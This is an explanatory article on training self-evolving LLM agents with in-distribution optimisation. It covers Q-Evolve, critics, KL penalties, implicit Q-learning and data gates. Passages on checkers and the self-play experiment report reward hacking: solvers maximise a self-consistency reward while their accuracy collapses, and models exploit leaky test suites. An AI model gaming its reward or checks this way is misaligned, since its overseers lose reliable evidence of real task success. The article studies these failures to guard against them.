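# In-distribution optimisation for self-evolving LLM agents

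## What self-evolving agents are and why their own data can mislead them

In-distribution optimisation is a way of training self-evolving agents, which are artificial intelligence systems built around a large language model (LLM). An agent acts in an environment over several steps. At each step, the model reads an observation, such as a description of a room, and writes an action, such as a command to open a drawer. A self-evolving agent learns from records of its own attempts. In each round of training, its developers let it try a set of tasks, score what it did and adjust the model, which they then use in the next round. In-distribution optimisation keeps each adjustment close to the behaviour in the current round's records, because scores for other behaviour are guesses unsupported by evidence.

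The topic takes its name from *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, June 2026), which introduced Q-Evolve, a method that trains an agent on a mixture of expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. The term "self-evolving" is also used more broadly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that improve autonomously by interacting with an environment, and uses "misevolution" for cases where this process goes in unintended and sometimes harmful directions.

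*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement more formally. It describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ is the scaffold around the model (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Self-improvement is a lasting change to θ or Σ caused by the agent's own activity. Anything the model learns during a task but loses when the task ends does not count. Q-Evolve changes θ. *EvoSCM* (2026) and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) also class agents that rewrite only their prompts, memory or tools as self-evolving, but the weights of these agents stay fixed, and they raise different problems.

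### One household task and its record

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text game of household chores that has since become a standard test for LLM agents. In one sample game, the task is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub basin. The opening text lists 17 fixtures in a bathroom, including six drawers, and gives no hint of where a cloth might be. The player goes to drawer 5, opens it, finds a candle and closes it. The player then goes to the countertop, finds two cloths, takes one to the sink basin, cleans it, walks to the bathtub basin and puts it in. This takes nine commands, and the game announces a win only after the last one. A command that fails gets the reply "Nothing happens", and the game stops after 50 steps even if the task is unfinished.

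A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including its observations, actions and final reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each thing the model might write next, given the task and everything so far. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) writes the policy as π_θ and defines the history at step t as the task followed by all earlier reasoning, actions and observations. Training changes θ, and therefore the probabilities. If an update makes "go to countertop 1" more likely at the start of a bathroom task, the agent will open fewer drawers.

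The reward can mislead because it is sparse. It arrives once, at the end, and applies equally to all nine commands, so the detour to drawer 5 is rewarded as much as washing the cloth. Conversely, an agent that finds and washes the cloth but leaves it on the wrong fixture gets no reward for eight sensible steps. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. The same problem applies to whatever the model writes before it acts. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) turns off written reasoning altogether, partly because rewarding the whole trajectory can reinforce wrong intermediate thoughts that happened to precede a success.

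A common remedy is a critic, a second model that predicts the eventual reward from a situation, with or without an action. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) contrasts critics, which learn from final outcomes alone to predict how an unfinished attempt will end, with models that judge steps already written and need a label for each step. Suppose the critic puts the chance of success at 40% when the agent reaches the countertop and at 60% once the agent holds a cloth. The step reward, a score for a single action, is then about 0.2 for picking up the cloth. Visiting an irrelevant drawer leaves the prediction unchanged, so its step reward is about zero.

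Q-Evolve combines these pieces in a loop. Zhang and colleagues first train the model to imitate expert demonstrations. In each round, they pool the demonstrations with the agent's own attempts, train a critic on the pool, turn the critic's forecasts into step rewards, and update the policy on the same pool while limiting how much the policy can change. The updated policy then produces new attempts for the next round.

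They test the method on three benchmarks, ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. ALFWorld has 3,827 tasks of six types, according to *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), and all six involve finding an object and doing something with it. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent follows one of 12,087 written instructions and is rewarded only when it buys something, with a score between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches the instruction. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 text-based tasks drawn from elementary-school science, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and the agent can earn part of the score by completing optional subgoals.

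### Where the scores stop being reliable

A critic returns a number for any command, including commands that appear in no recorded trajectory. Suppose every trajectory in the pool shows cloths going into a sink basin, and the policy now starts to favour cleaning the cloth in the toilet. With no recorded outcome for that action, the critic relies on whatever similarity it has learned between toilets and sinks, and its estimate may be far too high. This is worse than ordinary error because each training update moves the policy towards the actions with the highest scores, including those scored too high by mistake. The lay summary of Zhang and colleagues' paper gives this problem as the motive for Q-Evolve, which scores and improves the agent on the same set of experiences because step scores become unreliable in situations the scoring model has never seen.

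Three terms help describe how the recorded data can differ from what the agent now does. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the recorded trajectories. In Q-Evolve's pool, it is a mixture of the expert and the agent. The support of the data is the set of situations and actions that appear in the data or plausibly could have. Washing a cloth in the second sink basin would probably fall within the support even if no trajectory showed it, but washing one in the toilet would not. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations and actions in the training data and those the agent now encounters or produces.

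To keep the shift small, developers need a measure of it, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies p and q in the same situation it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)],

where the sum runs over all possible actions a. The result is zero when the policies are identical. Take a policy that goes to the countertop or to a drawer with equal probability, and an update that shifts the odds to 90 and 10. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the new policy sometimes takes an action to which the old one gave no probability at all, the divergence is infinite. Language models give nearly every string some tiny probability, so in practice the figure is merely large, but the effect is similar: a penalty on KL divergence makes it expensive to move outside the support. Q-Evolve's training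 objective includes such a term, which measures the distance to a reference policy, a fixed earlier version from which the agent should not stray far. Not every method has one. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) counts GRPO among the training algorithms with an explicit KL penalty, and DAPO among those that only clip the size of each change.

### Three meanings of "in-distribution"

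Zhang and colleagues treat behaviour as in-distribution when the current round's data cover it. They say that every update in the loop stays within "the in-distribution data of that iteration". These data are a particular pool of trajectories, which changes each time the agent collects new ones.

Other work sets the boundary at what the original model could plausibly have produced before any training on the task. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* calls this the agent's capability boundary and proposes a weight-update method meant to get past it. The two boundaries can differ greatly. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the untrained Llama-2-7B model completed none of the ALFWorld test tasks, so a successful expert demonstration was presumably well outside what it would have written on its own. But Q-Evolve treats the behaviour in that demonstration as in-distribution once the demonstration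 is in the pool.

The term can also refer to tasks. Shridhar and colleagues divide ALFWorld's test games into 140 that take place in rooms from the training set, with the objects rearranged, and 134 in rooms that the agent has never entered. They use the first set to measure in-distribution generalisation and the second to measure out-of-distribution generalisation, and *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) still labels them that way. People who use an agent have a similar concern, which is whether the tasks they give it resemble those it trained on. Keeping an update within the round's data doesn't ensure this, since the data may come entirely from the same thirty kitchens.

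Restricting each update to the current round's data also allows the policy to change a lot over many rounds. Suppose a rule lets no action's probability grow by more than half in a single round. An action that starts at 1% can then reach 1.5%. It will appear more often in the next round's data, and the same rule then lets it reach 2.25%. After ten rounds it can reach about 58%. Each update was in-distribution when it was made, but the final policy may still do things that the original model almost never did. That can be the purpose of the training, but it means that a series of small, well-supported steps is no evidence that the agent has stayed near its starting point. A penalty measured from the original model would limit the total change, whereas one measured from each round's starting policy limits only the change in that round.

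### How errors compound within an attempt

An agent that is good at each step can still often fail long tasks. If it acts correctly 98% of the time, it completes a 30-step task with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, and a 50-step task with probability of about 36%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them makes the task fail. Neither assumption holds exactly in ALFWorld. Opening the wrong drawer uses only a step or two out of 50, so real agents can do better than the formula. But errors also come in runs. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent that always picks its most probable command tends to repeat a failed one, because the environment's reply, "Nothing happens", contains no information about what to try instead. They had to add a search for alternative commands to get it unstuck.

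The theory of imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert, gives a more careful account of why errors beget errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. A learner studies the expert's trajectories until it disagrees with the expert only a fraction ε of the time, in the situations that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, π the learner's policy and π* the expert's, then

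J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square comes from two separate factors of T. The learner has T opportunities to make its first mistake, each with probability of about ε. After that mistake, it may be in a situation that the expert never encountered and so never demonstrated. Nothing in its training limits its behaviour there, so it can go wrong at every remaining step, of which there may be nearly T. With ε at 2% and T at 30, the bound allows an extra cost of 18 out of a possible 30. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues, who credit the result to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, point to problems in which the cost does grow with the square of T.

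In their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data. The training data therefore includes situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself meets, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When recovery is easy, u is small, and with u at 1 and the same 2% error rate, the extra cost falls from 18 to 0.6. If one wrong action can spoil everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

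ALFWorld compares two identical agents, one trained with DAgger in a text game and the other on the same number of fixed demonstrations. Both were then tested in the simulated three-dimensional homes that the text describes. The DAgger agent completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in new ones, against 6% and 5% for the other agent. The gain is smaller in new rooms, where practising on its own mistakes cannot teach an agent an unfamiliar layout.

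### How errors pass from one round to the next

Like DAgger, a self-evolving agent trains on situations it reached by itself, including those its mistakes led to. Unlike DAgger, it has no expert to give the right answer in each situation. A hand-written program could serve as the expert in ALFWorld, but most tasks worth automating have no such program. The agent's records contain only what it did and how the attempt ended, so the critic's estimates have to replace the expert's answers.

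Errors in those estimates can carry over into later rounds because, as Ren and colleagues note, the agent's own policy determines the distribution of its training data. If a critic overrates opening drawers, the update makes the agent do it more often, and the next round's trajectories contain more of it, including some successful ones. The final reward provides a check, since an agent that spends all 50 steps opening drawers will fail and the next critic can learn from that failure. But a habit that wastes three steps and never causes a failure can persist indefinitely, because it doesn't affect a reward for success alone unless the training discounts later rewards.

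Keeping the critic fixed would remove this feedback loop but create a different problem. Li, Jiang and colleagues observe in *No More Stale Feedback* that an agent's trajectories and typical errors change as it trains, so a fixed critic's feedback becomes less and less useful. Q-Evolve retrains its critic every round on the current data. This keeps the critic up to date, but the critic then learns partly from trajectories that its own earlier scores helped to shape. Over many rounds, that dependence can contribute to collapse, a large loss of performance or variety.

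## Choosing which trajectories to train on

The data pool for a round determines what the critic can learn and which actions count as in-distribution, so choosing what goes into it is the first decision in the loop. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) treats data selection as a separate stage between collecting data and updating the model. Developers have to decide which attempts to keep and, if a model also invents the practice tasks, which tasks to keep.

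### Expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts

Before its first round, Q-Evolve trains the model to imitate expert demonstrations, a method known as behavioural cloning. The training minimises

−Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t),

where a_t is the expert's action at step t, h_t is the history up to that point, and the sum runs over all the expert's actions. An expert action to which the model gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, while one at 90% adds only 0.1. The training therefore has most effect on expert actions that the model was unlikely to take.

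The later rounds depend on this warm start. The untrained Llama-2-7B model won no ALFWorld games, so its own attempts would have contained no successes, and a critic trained on them would have learned to always predict failure. Zhang and colleagues report that after imitation alone, the same model completed 60% of the tasks in familiar rooms and 67% in new ones.

More demonstrations help only up to a point. *From History to State* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different numbers of expert WebShop trajectories and tested each version on the same 100 shopping goals. The success rate rose from 16% with 25 trajectories to 57% with 1,000, and using every available trajectory gave about the same result. Demonstrations also contain few of the situations that follow an agent's mistakes. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes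 this weakness to earlier imitation-only methods.

The agent's own attempts supply those situations, since they include both failures and successes. According to a third-party summary of *Self-evolving LLM Agents with In-distribution Optimization*, the demonstrations give the critic reliable examples of success, and the agent's attempts give it examples of the plausible but wrong actions this agent tends to take. If the pool held only demonstrations, nearly every trajectory would end well. The critic would have no record of what happens after a clean cloth goes onto the wrong fixture, and could predict success there too. In a pool of only a weak agent's attempts, successes would be too rare for the critic to learn much from them.

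A simpler approach is rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only the agent's successful attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it raised the average score across the three benchmarks only from 62.1 to 63.8, and on ALFWorld's new rooms it did slightly worse than imitating the experts alone. One likely reason is that an agent's successes consist mostly of actions it already favoured. But successful attempts can be more useful than this comparison suggests. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, an agent keeps its weights fixed and looks up its past successes as examples when it starts a new task. Accumulating those successes was enough to raise its ALFWorld score from 73% to 89%.

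Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTGYM*, used a gradual version of the same filter. They first trained a model on 6,130 demonstrations from 11 environments, including the three that Q-Evolve uses. The "experts" here were partly other models, such as GPT-4-Turbo, and partly crowd workers. In each round they pooled the agent's new attempts with the original demonstrations and trained the policy to maximise the average of

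r(τ) · log π_θ(τ),

where τ is a trajectory and r(τ) is its final reward, between 0 and 1. A failed attempt has a reward of zero and drops out of the average. A WebShop purchase that half matches the instruction counts half as much as a perfect one. This makes it unnecessary to choose a cut-off, but the method learns nothing from an attempt that fails completely. Q-Evolve can use such an attempt, because its critic can give individual steps negative scores and the update then makes those steps less likely.

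### Penalties taken from the environment's text

Some mistakes are visible in the record without a critic. Text environments usually report when a command fails, and Zhang and colleagues use simple rules to turn those reports into penalties:

| What the record shows | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The agent's output has the wrong format | −0.3 |
| The action is invalid in the current situation | −0.2 |
| The observation is the same as before the action | −0.1 |
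| None of these | 0 |

The rules work on the stored text, so nobody has to replay the attempt or label it by hand. Suppose the agent in the bathroom task tries to take a cloth from a drawer that contains only a candle. The game returns "Nothing happens". A rule can treat this message as a sign of an invalid action and apply a penalty of 0.2. The penalty accounts for a wasted step that the final reward would not reflect if the agent went on to win the game.

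These penalties help train the critic but are not part of the step rewards used to update the policy. Their effect is moderate. According to the third-party summary, adding them raised ALFWorld scores after one round from 83.6 to 87.9 in familiar rooms and from 82.7 to 86.6 in new ones.

The method fails when the environment's text is vague or missing. If a web form discards an entry without showing a message, the rules have nothing to match. An unchanged observation can also be harmless, as when an agent waiting for water to boil reads the same description twice. Most importantly, the rules detect whether a command worked but not whether it was a good idea. Putting the clean cloth on the wrong fixture is a valid action with an ordinary reply, so it scores zero, as does buying the wrong lamp in WebShop.

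*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) introduces RePro, a method that could catch such steps. After an attempt ends and its outcome is known, the agent's own model reviews the record and assesses how much progress each step made. The model first has to learn to do this from examples, which the developers generated with another model, DeepSeek. RePro improved success on WebShop, ALFWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its assessments cover more than fixed rules can, but a model that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake when it assesses its own steps.

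### What an imperfect checker lets through

ALFWorld's program determines whether the player has won, so a trajectory recorded as a success did succeed. Many useful tasks, like booking a flight or fixing a bug, have no such program, so developers may identify successful attempts with a checker, such as software tests or a language model acting as a judge. A checker used this way is a data gate, a rule that determines which self-generated tasks or trajectories may enter the training data.

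Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct trajectories and 20% of wrong ones. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, then in 100 attempts the checker accepts, on average, 57 of the 60 correct trajectories and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted trajectories are wrong. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the checker accepts 28.5 correct trajectories and 14 wrong ones, so 33% of the accepted trajectories are wrong. At a 10% success rate, 65% are wrong.

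In general, if s is the agent's success rate, t the share of correct trajectories that the checker accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then

wrong share of accepted data = (1 − s)f / [st + (1 − s)f].

The checker is equally accurate in all three cases, but a weaker agent produces more wrong trajectories and fewer correct ones, so a larger share of the accepted data is wrong. This share also varies within a single agent's data when tasks differ in difficulty. An agent with an overall success rate of 60% may succeed in 90% of attempts on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. About 2% of its accepted data on the easy tasks would then be wrong, compared with 65% on the hard tasks, where it has most to learn.

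Real checkers can be worse than this one. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested language models as judges of web agents' trajectories. One judge used GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. Its precision, the share of trajectories it called successful that really were, was between 61% and 65%, depending on whether it saw a screenshot, a text outline of the page, both or neither. More than a third of the trajectories it accepted were therefore failures. The benchmark ranks judges by precision because false acceptances put failed attempts into the training data.

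Wrong examples in the pool do not necessarily make the agent worse. In the 30% case, 67% of the accepted trajectories are correct, so an agent that learned to reproduce them would still improve. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. The outcome depends on Youden's index,

J = t − f,

which is 0.75 in the example. When J is above zero, training gradually eliminates wrong solutions. When it is zero, training has no overall tendency either way, and when it is negative, wrong solutions take over. On this analysis, the example checker would slow the agent's progress without reversing it.

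But an average acceptance rate can hide a specific weakness. If the checker always accepts one kind of wrong solution, solutions of that kind pass more often than correct ones, and training can favour them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined sets of software tests that accepted some wrong programs. Three unrelated models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before any training, and the tests then rewarded those outputs. The models' attempts during training also exposed 74 faulty sets of tests that an earlier audit had classed as sound. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about what a checker lets through by running it on the agent's actual mistakes.

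A checker that looks only at the result will also miss faults along the way. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct records from a simulated customer-support desk and inserted a single fault into each. Four of the fault types left the final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty records, depending on the type, but it would have flagged the correct originals at the same rate because the text it read was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct records. The support desk is scripted and predictable, so step-by-step checking may be less accurate on messier records.

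### An experiment with and without a data gate

The analysis in *Rate or Fate?* assumes a fixed set of tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model also writes its own tasks, as in self-play. It uses one 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in two roles. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and as the solver, it predicts what the program will print. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often, so training favours harder tasks.

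An execution gate between the two roles runs each proposed program twice and admits the task only if the program works and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format enters the training pool.

The solver is trained with one of two rewards. The grounded reward checks its answer against the Python interpreter's output. For the self-consistency reward, the solver answers each question 16 times, and each answer's reward is the fraction of the 16 that agree with it. If 12 of the answers are "7", each of those 12 gets 0.75, even if 7 is wrong. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver fails, and it also has two versions. The grounded version checks the solver's answers against the interpreter's output, and the ungrounded version checks them against the output the proposer gave.

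Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small artificial language of 15 operators. Its programs always return a single whole number, and the same input always gives the same result. They ran seven combinations of gate and rewards on both tasks, with these final accuracies:

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
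| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the solver learned with the gate and collapsed without it under every reward tested. Even a solver that was never given a correct answer reached an accuracy of 0.67 with the gate. Without it, accuracy fell below 0.01, far lower than before training. All the runs also had a KL penalty and a limit on the size of each policy change, but neither prevented the collapse at the strengths used.

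The ungated Python runs failed in two ways. With the self-consistency reward, the solver learned to give the same answer 16 times regardless of whether it was right. Within about 200 training steps, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy close to zero. Ambiguous tasks made this easier, so bad data earned higher rewards than good data. With the grounded reward, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the system, such as the order in which Python printed a set. The interpreter's output was then no longer a stable correct answer, so the solver learned little from a reward based on it.

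The artificial language cannot produce such programs. The two ungated runs with a grounded solver stayed near their starting accuracy there, at 0.50 and 0.58, while both ungated runs with the self-consistency reward declined. An environment that always gives one definite result can therefore partly replace the gate. The artificial-language figures come from 150 test questions, so each has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The drop to 0.18 far exceeds that margin, but the gated runs' improvement over the starting accuracy is much less certain.

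Pu and colleagues also report that a grounded proposer made the ungated self-consistency solver collapse faster on Python. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and attribute it to the proposer's cleaner tasks, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. On the artificial language, however, the run with the grounded proposer ended with a higher accuracy (0.38) than the run without it (0.18).

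### How much leakage the gate can tolerate

To find out how strict the gate has to be, Pu and colleagues let through a fixed fraction of the Python tasks that had failed the execution check. They used the ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency solver throughout:

| Failed tasks admitted | Accuracy on Python output prediction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

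The gap between the solver's training reward and its accuracy on the training tasks widened much earlier, and had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 at a leak of 5%. A broader test that included other kinds of problem was slower to show the decline. At a leak of 40%, the model still scored 0.329 on this test, slightly above its starting score of 0.313, although it had almost entirely lost the skill it was practising.

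The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on the quality of the proposer as well as the leak rate. If half of the proposed programs are valid, a 40% leak makes 29% of the admitted tasks invalid. If the proposer gets worse and only a tenth are valid, the same leak makes 78% invalid. This feedback is absent when the tasks are fixed. With a 40% leak, the gate has a Youden's index of 0.6 as a checker, well above the threshold of zero in *Rate or Fate?*, yet the model collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play needs a stricter threshold. Their experiment does not isolate self-play as the cause, though, because the solver's reward in these runs was computed without access to correct answers, whereas *Rate or Fate?* analyses a reward that is merely noisy.

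In a further run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict throughout. Oddly, the same leak did little harm when it was present from the start, though the difference may partly reflect chance variation between runs. Neither result suggests that loosening the gate helps. Even with a strict gate, useful tasks eventually ran low, and late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of new tasks at the right difficulty for the solver and suggest adding tasks from outside.

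### From self-made tasks to fixed environments

People designed the tasks in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld in advance, and a program calculates the final reward. An agent that gets worse can fill its pool with poor attempts, but it cannot add impossible tasks or change what counts as success. Among Pu and colleagues' ungated runs, the closest match is the artificial language with a grounded solver, which did not collapse. Their results therefore give little reason to expect Q-Evolve to fail on these benchmarks because it lacks an execution gate.

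The match is only partial, because predicting a program's output takes one answer, whereas an agent may take dozens of actions before it gets a reward. Q-Evolve also relies on a critic's estimates for its step rewards, and a gate that checks whether a task is valid does not correct those estimates. The real final rewards and the expert demonstrations limit how far the estimates can drift, but no run in *Survive or Collapse* tests this setup.

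The experiment is more relevant to agents that generate their own tasks. *WebRL* (2024) trains a web agent on new tasks derived from its failed attempts and uses a learned model to judge the results, so the task and the reward could both be wrong, much as in an ungated run. WebRL still reports steady improvement from round to round, so training without an execution gate does not always lead to collapse, at least over the rounds tested.

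A gate for such tasks is also harder to build. Running a Python program twice is easy, but no equally simple test shows whether a website sells the item a generated task asks for, or whether the right answer will be the same tomorrow. Developers could admit a task only after several attempts have reached the same confirmed result. That would remove many faulty tasks, but also every valid task that the agent cannot yet complete.

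## Scoring each step without guessing about untried actions

Once the pool for a round is complete, Q-Evolve trains a critic on it. Zhang and colleagues base this critic on implicit Q-learning, a 2021 method that never uses the critic's value estimates for actions missing from the data.

### How a final reward reaches earlier steps

A critic of this kind has two parts. V(s) predicts the eventual reward from a situation s, and Q(s, a) predicts it if the agent takes action a there. For an LLM agent, s is the history at that step. The Bellman equation, a standard result in reinforcement learning, links the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it:

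Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation the action leads to, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the action's result is partly random, the equation averages over the possible next situations. A Bellman backup replaces the current estimate on the left with the value on the right.

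In the bathroom task, the first backup gives a value of 1 to the last of the nine commands, which puts the cloth in the bathtub basin. The second gives a value of γ to walking to the basin, because that leads to a situation whose best action is now worth 1. After nine backups, the first command has a value of about 0.92 if γ is 0.99. The critic can then rate a sensible first command highly, although the game gave no reward for it.

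A neural network instead trains on many recorded steps at once, reducing the squared gap between the two sides of the equation. For every step except the last, the right-hand side is mostly the network's own prediction about the next situation. Training one prediction towards another is called bootstrapping, and it carries errors as well as the reward back towards the start of the trajectory.

### Why the maximum picks out mistakes

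The pool shows what happened after a few actions in each situation, but the maximum in the Bellman equation covers every possible action, including untried ones. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that this often leads to overestimating the values of actions.

This happens even if the critic is no more likely to guess too high than too low. If 20 untried commands are all worth 0, and the critic's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.37 on average. With 100 commands, it will be about 0.50. An LLM agent can write almost any string of text, so it has far more than 100 candidates. *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this unlimited choice with the 18 actions available in Atari video games.

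The critic also makes errors about recorded actions, but the data can correct those, since each recorded action has a known next situation or final reward. An agent that was still practising could also correct its errors about untried actions, by trying them and seeing them fail. With a fixed pool, there is no data to correct an inflated estimate of an untried action, so the estimate becomes the target for the preceding step, and then for the step before that.

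Kostrikov and colleagues divide earlier remedies into methods that restrict the policy to actions resembling the recorded ones and methods that train the critic to give low values to unfamiliar actions. Both require developers to choose a level of strictness that prevents the overestimates without keeping the policy too close to the one that produced the data.

Kostrikov and colleagues also suspect that keeping actions in-distribution is not enough, because the critic may still have to extrapolate. They propose in-sample learning, which trains the critic using only the values of recorded actions. This is stricter than staying within the support of the data, because it also excludes plausible actions that no trajectory shows, such as using the second sink basin.

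### Implicit Q-learning

The simplest in-sample method replaces the maximum with the value of the next recorded action. The critic then learns the average result of the behaviour policy. This avoids untried actions, but it underrates promising situations. If most attempts from a situation failed, the critic will give it a low value even when one attempt succeeded, and the step that led to that situation will also score low.

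Implicit Q-learning also uses only recorded actions, but it gives more influence to the better ones. It trains V and Q by minimising two losses:

L_V = average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

L_Q = average of [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]².

Both losses are averaged over the recorded steps. The first is a weighted squared error, in which 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the squared error by τ when an action turns out better than V(s) and by 1 − τ when it turns out worse. When τ is 0.5, the two weights are equal and V is the mean. When τ is 0.9, predicting too low gets nine times the weight of predicting too high, so V moves closer to the values of the best recorded actions. The resulting value is called the τ-expectile. The second loss is a Bellman backup with V(s′) in place of the maximum.

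As an example, take a situation from which the records show four different actions, three worth 0 and one worth 1. The loss is smallest where the upward and downward pulls on V balance:

τ(1 − V) = 3(1 − τ)V, so V = τ / (3 − 2τ).

| How the critic values the situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the recorded actions (τ = 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Expectile with τ = 0.7 | 0.44 |
| Expectile with τ = 0.9 | 0.75 |
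| Expectile with τ = 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Maximum over the recorded actions | 1 |
| Maximum over all actions, if the critic wrongly gives an untried one 1.4 | 1.4 |

A value of 1.4 is impossible because no attempt can earn more than 1, but it would still become the target for the preceding step. The expectile lies between the lowest and highest recorded values, so the error about the untried action doesn't affect it. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that the expectile approaches the highest value in the data as τ approaches 1, and that, with exact fitting, V never exceeds the true value of the best action within the data's support.

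The method needs separate Q and V functions to distinguish a good action from a lucky outcome. Suppose all four records were of the same action, such as a shop search that happened to show the right product once in four tries. The action is worth 0.25, but a critic that applied the 0.9 expectile directly to the four outcomes would value it at 0.75. Implicit Q-learning avoids this because Q first averages over everything that followed the action, which gives 0.25, and V applies the expectile only across different actions.

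Raising τ brings V closer to the value of the best action found so far, but V then depends on fewer records, so one overestimated Q-value can distort it more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, uses 0.7 in its sample code. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ reduced implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2%. To limit overestimates, Kostrikov and colleagues also train two Q-functions and use the lower estimate.

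One advantage of implicit Q-learning over simple averaging is stitching, which means combining good parts of different attempts. For example, one attempt might find the cloth immediately but leave it on the wrong fixture, while another searches six drawers first and then finishes correctly. A critic that recognises the two moments when the agent picks up the cloth as similar can give the direct start a high value, even though that attempt failed. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods based on the average did very poorly on tasks that require stitching, while implicit Q-learning did well.

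Text makes this harder. Two attempts at the same ALFWorld task begin with the same observation, but their histories differ as soon as the agent issues a different command. After a few steps, the critic will rarely have several records from exactly the same situation, so it has to generalise from similar histories. In-sample training removes the errors that come from maximising over untried actions, but the critic can still misvalue a situation in the pool if it generalises badly.

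Like Q-Evolve, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) combines expert demonstrations with attempts by an imitation-trained agent, and trains critics on both with losses based on implicit Q-learning. Its agent has three policies, each with its own critic.

### Giving more weight to steps near a known outcome

Most steps in the pool have no reward from the environment, so the targets for those steps come almost entirely from the critic's own predictions, which are poor early in training. According to a third-party summary of Zhang and colleagues' paper, this noise makes even implicit Q-learning difficult when rewards are sparse. The summary gives the following weight, by which Q-Evolve multiplies each step's error in both losses:

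w = 0.5(t/T + d) + 0.5.

Here t is the step's position in the trajectory, T is the trajectory's length, and d is 1 if the attempt ended with a reward above zero and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues' project page describes the same pattern, with higher weights for successful trajectories and for steps near the end, but does not give the formula.

| Attempt | Near the start | Halfway | Last step |
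|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Successful | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

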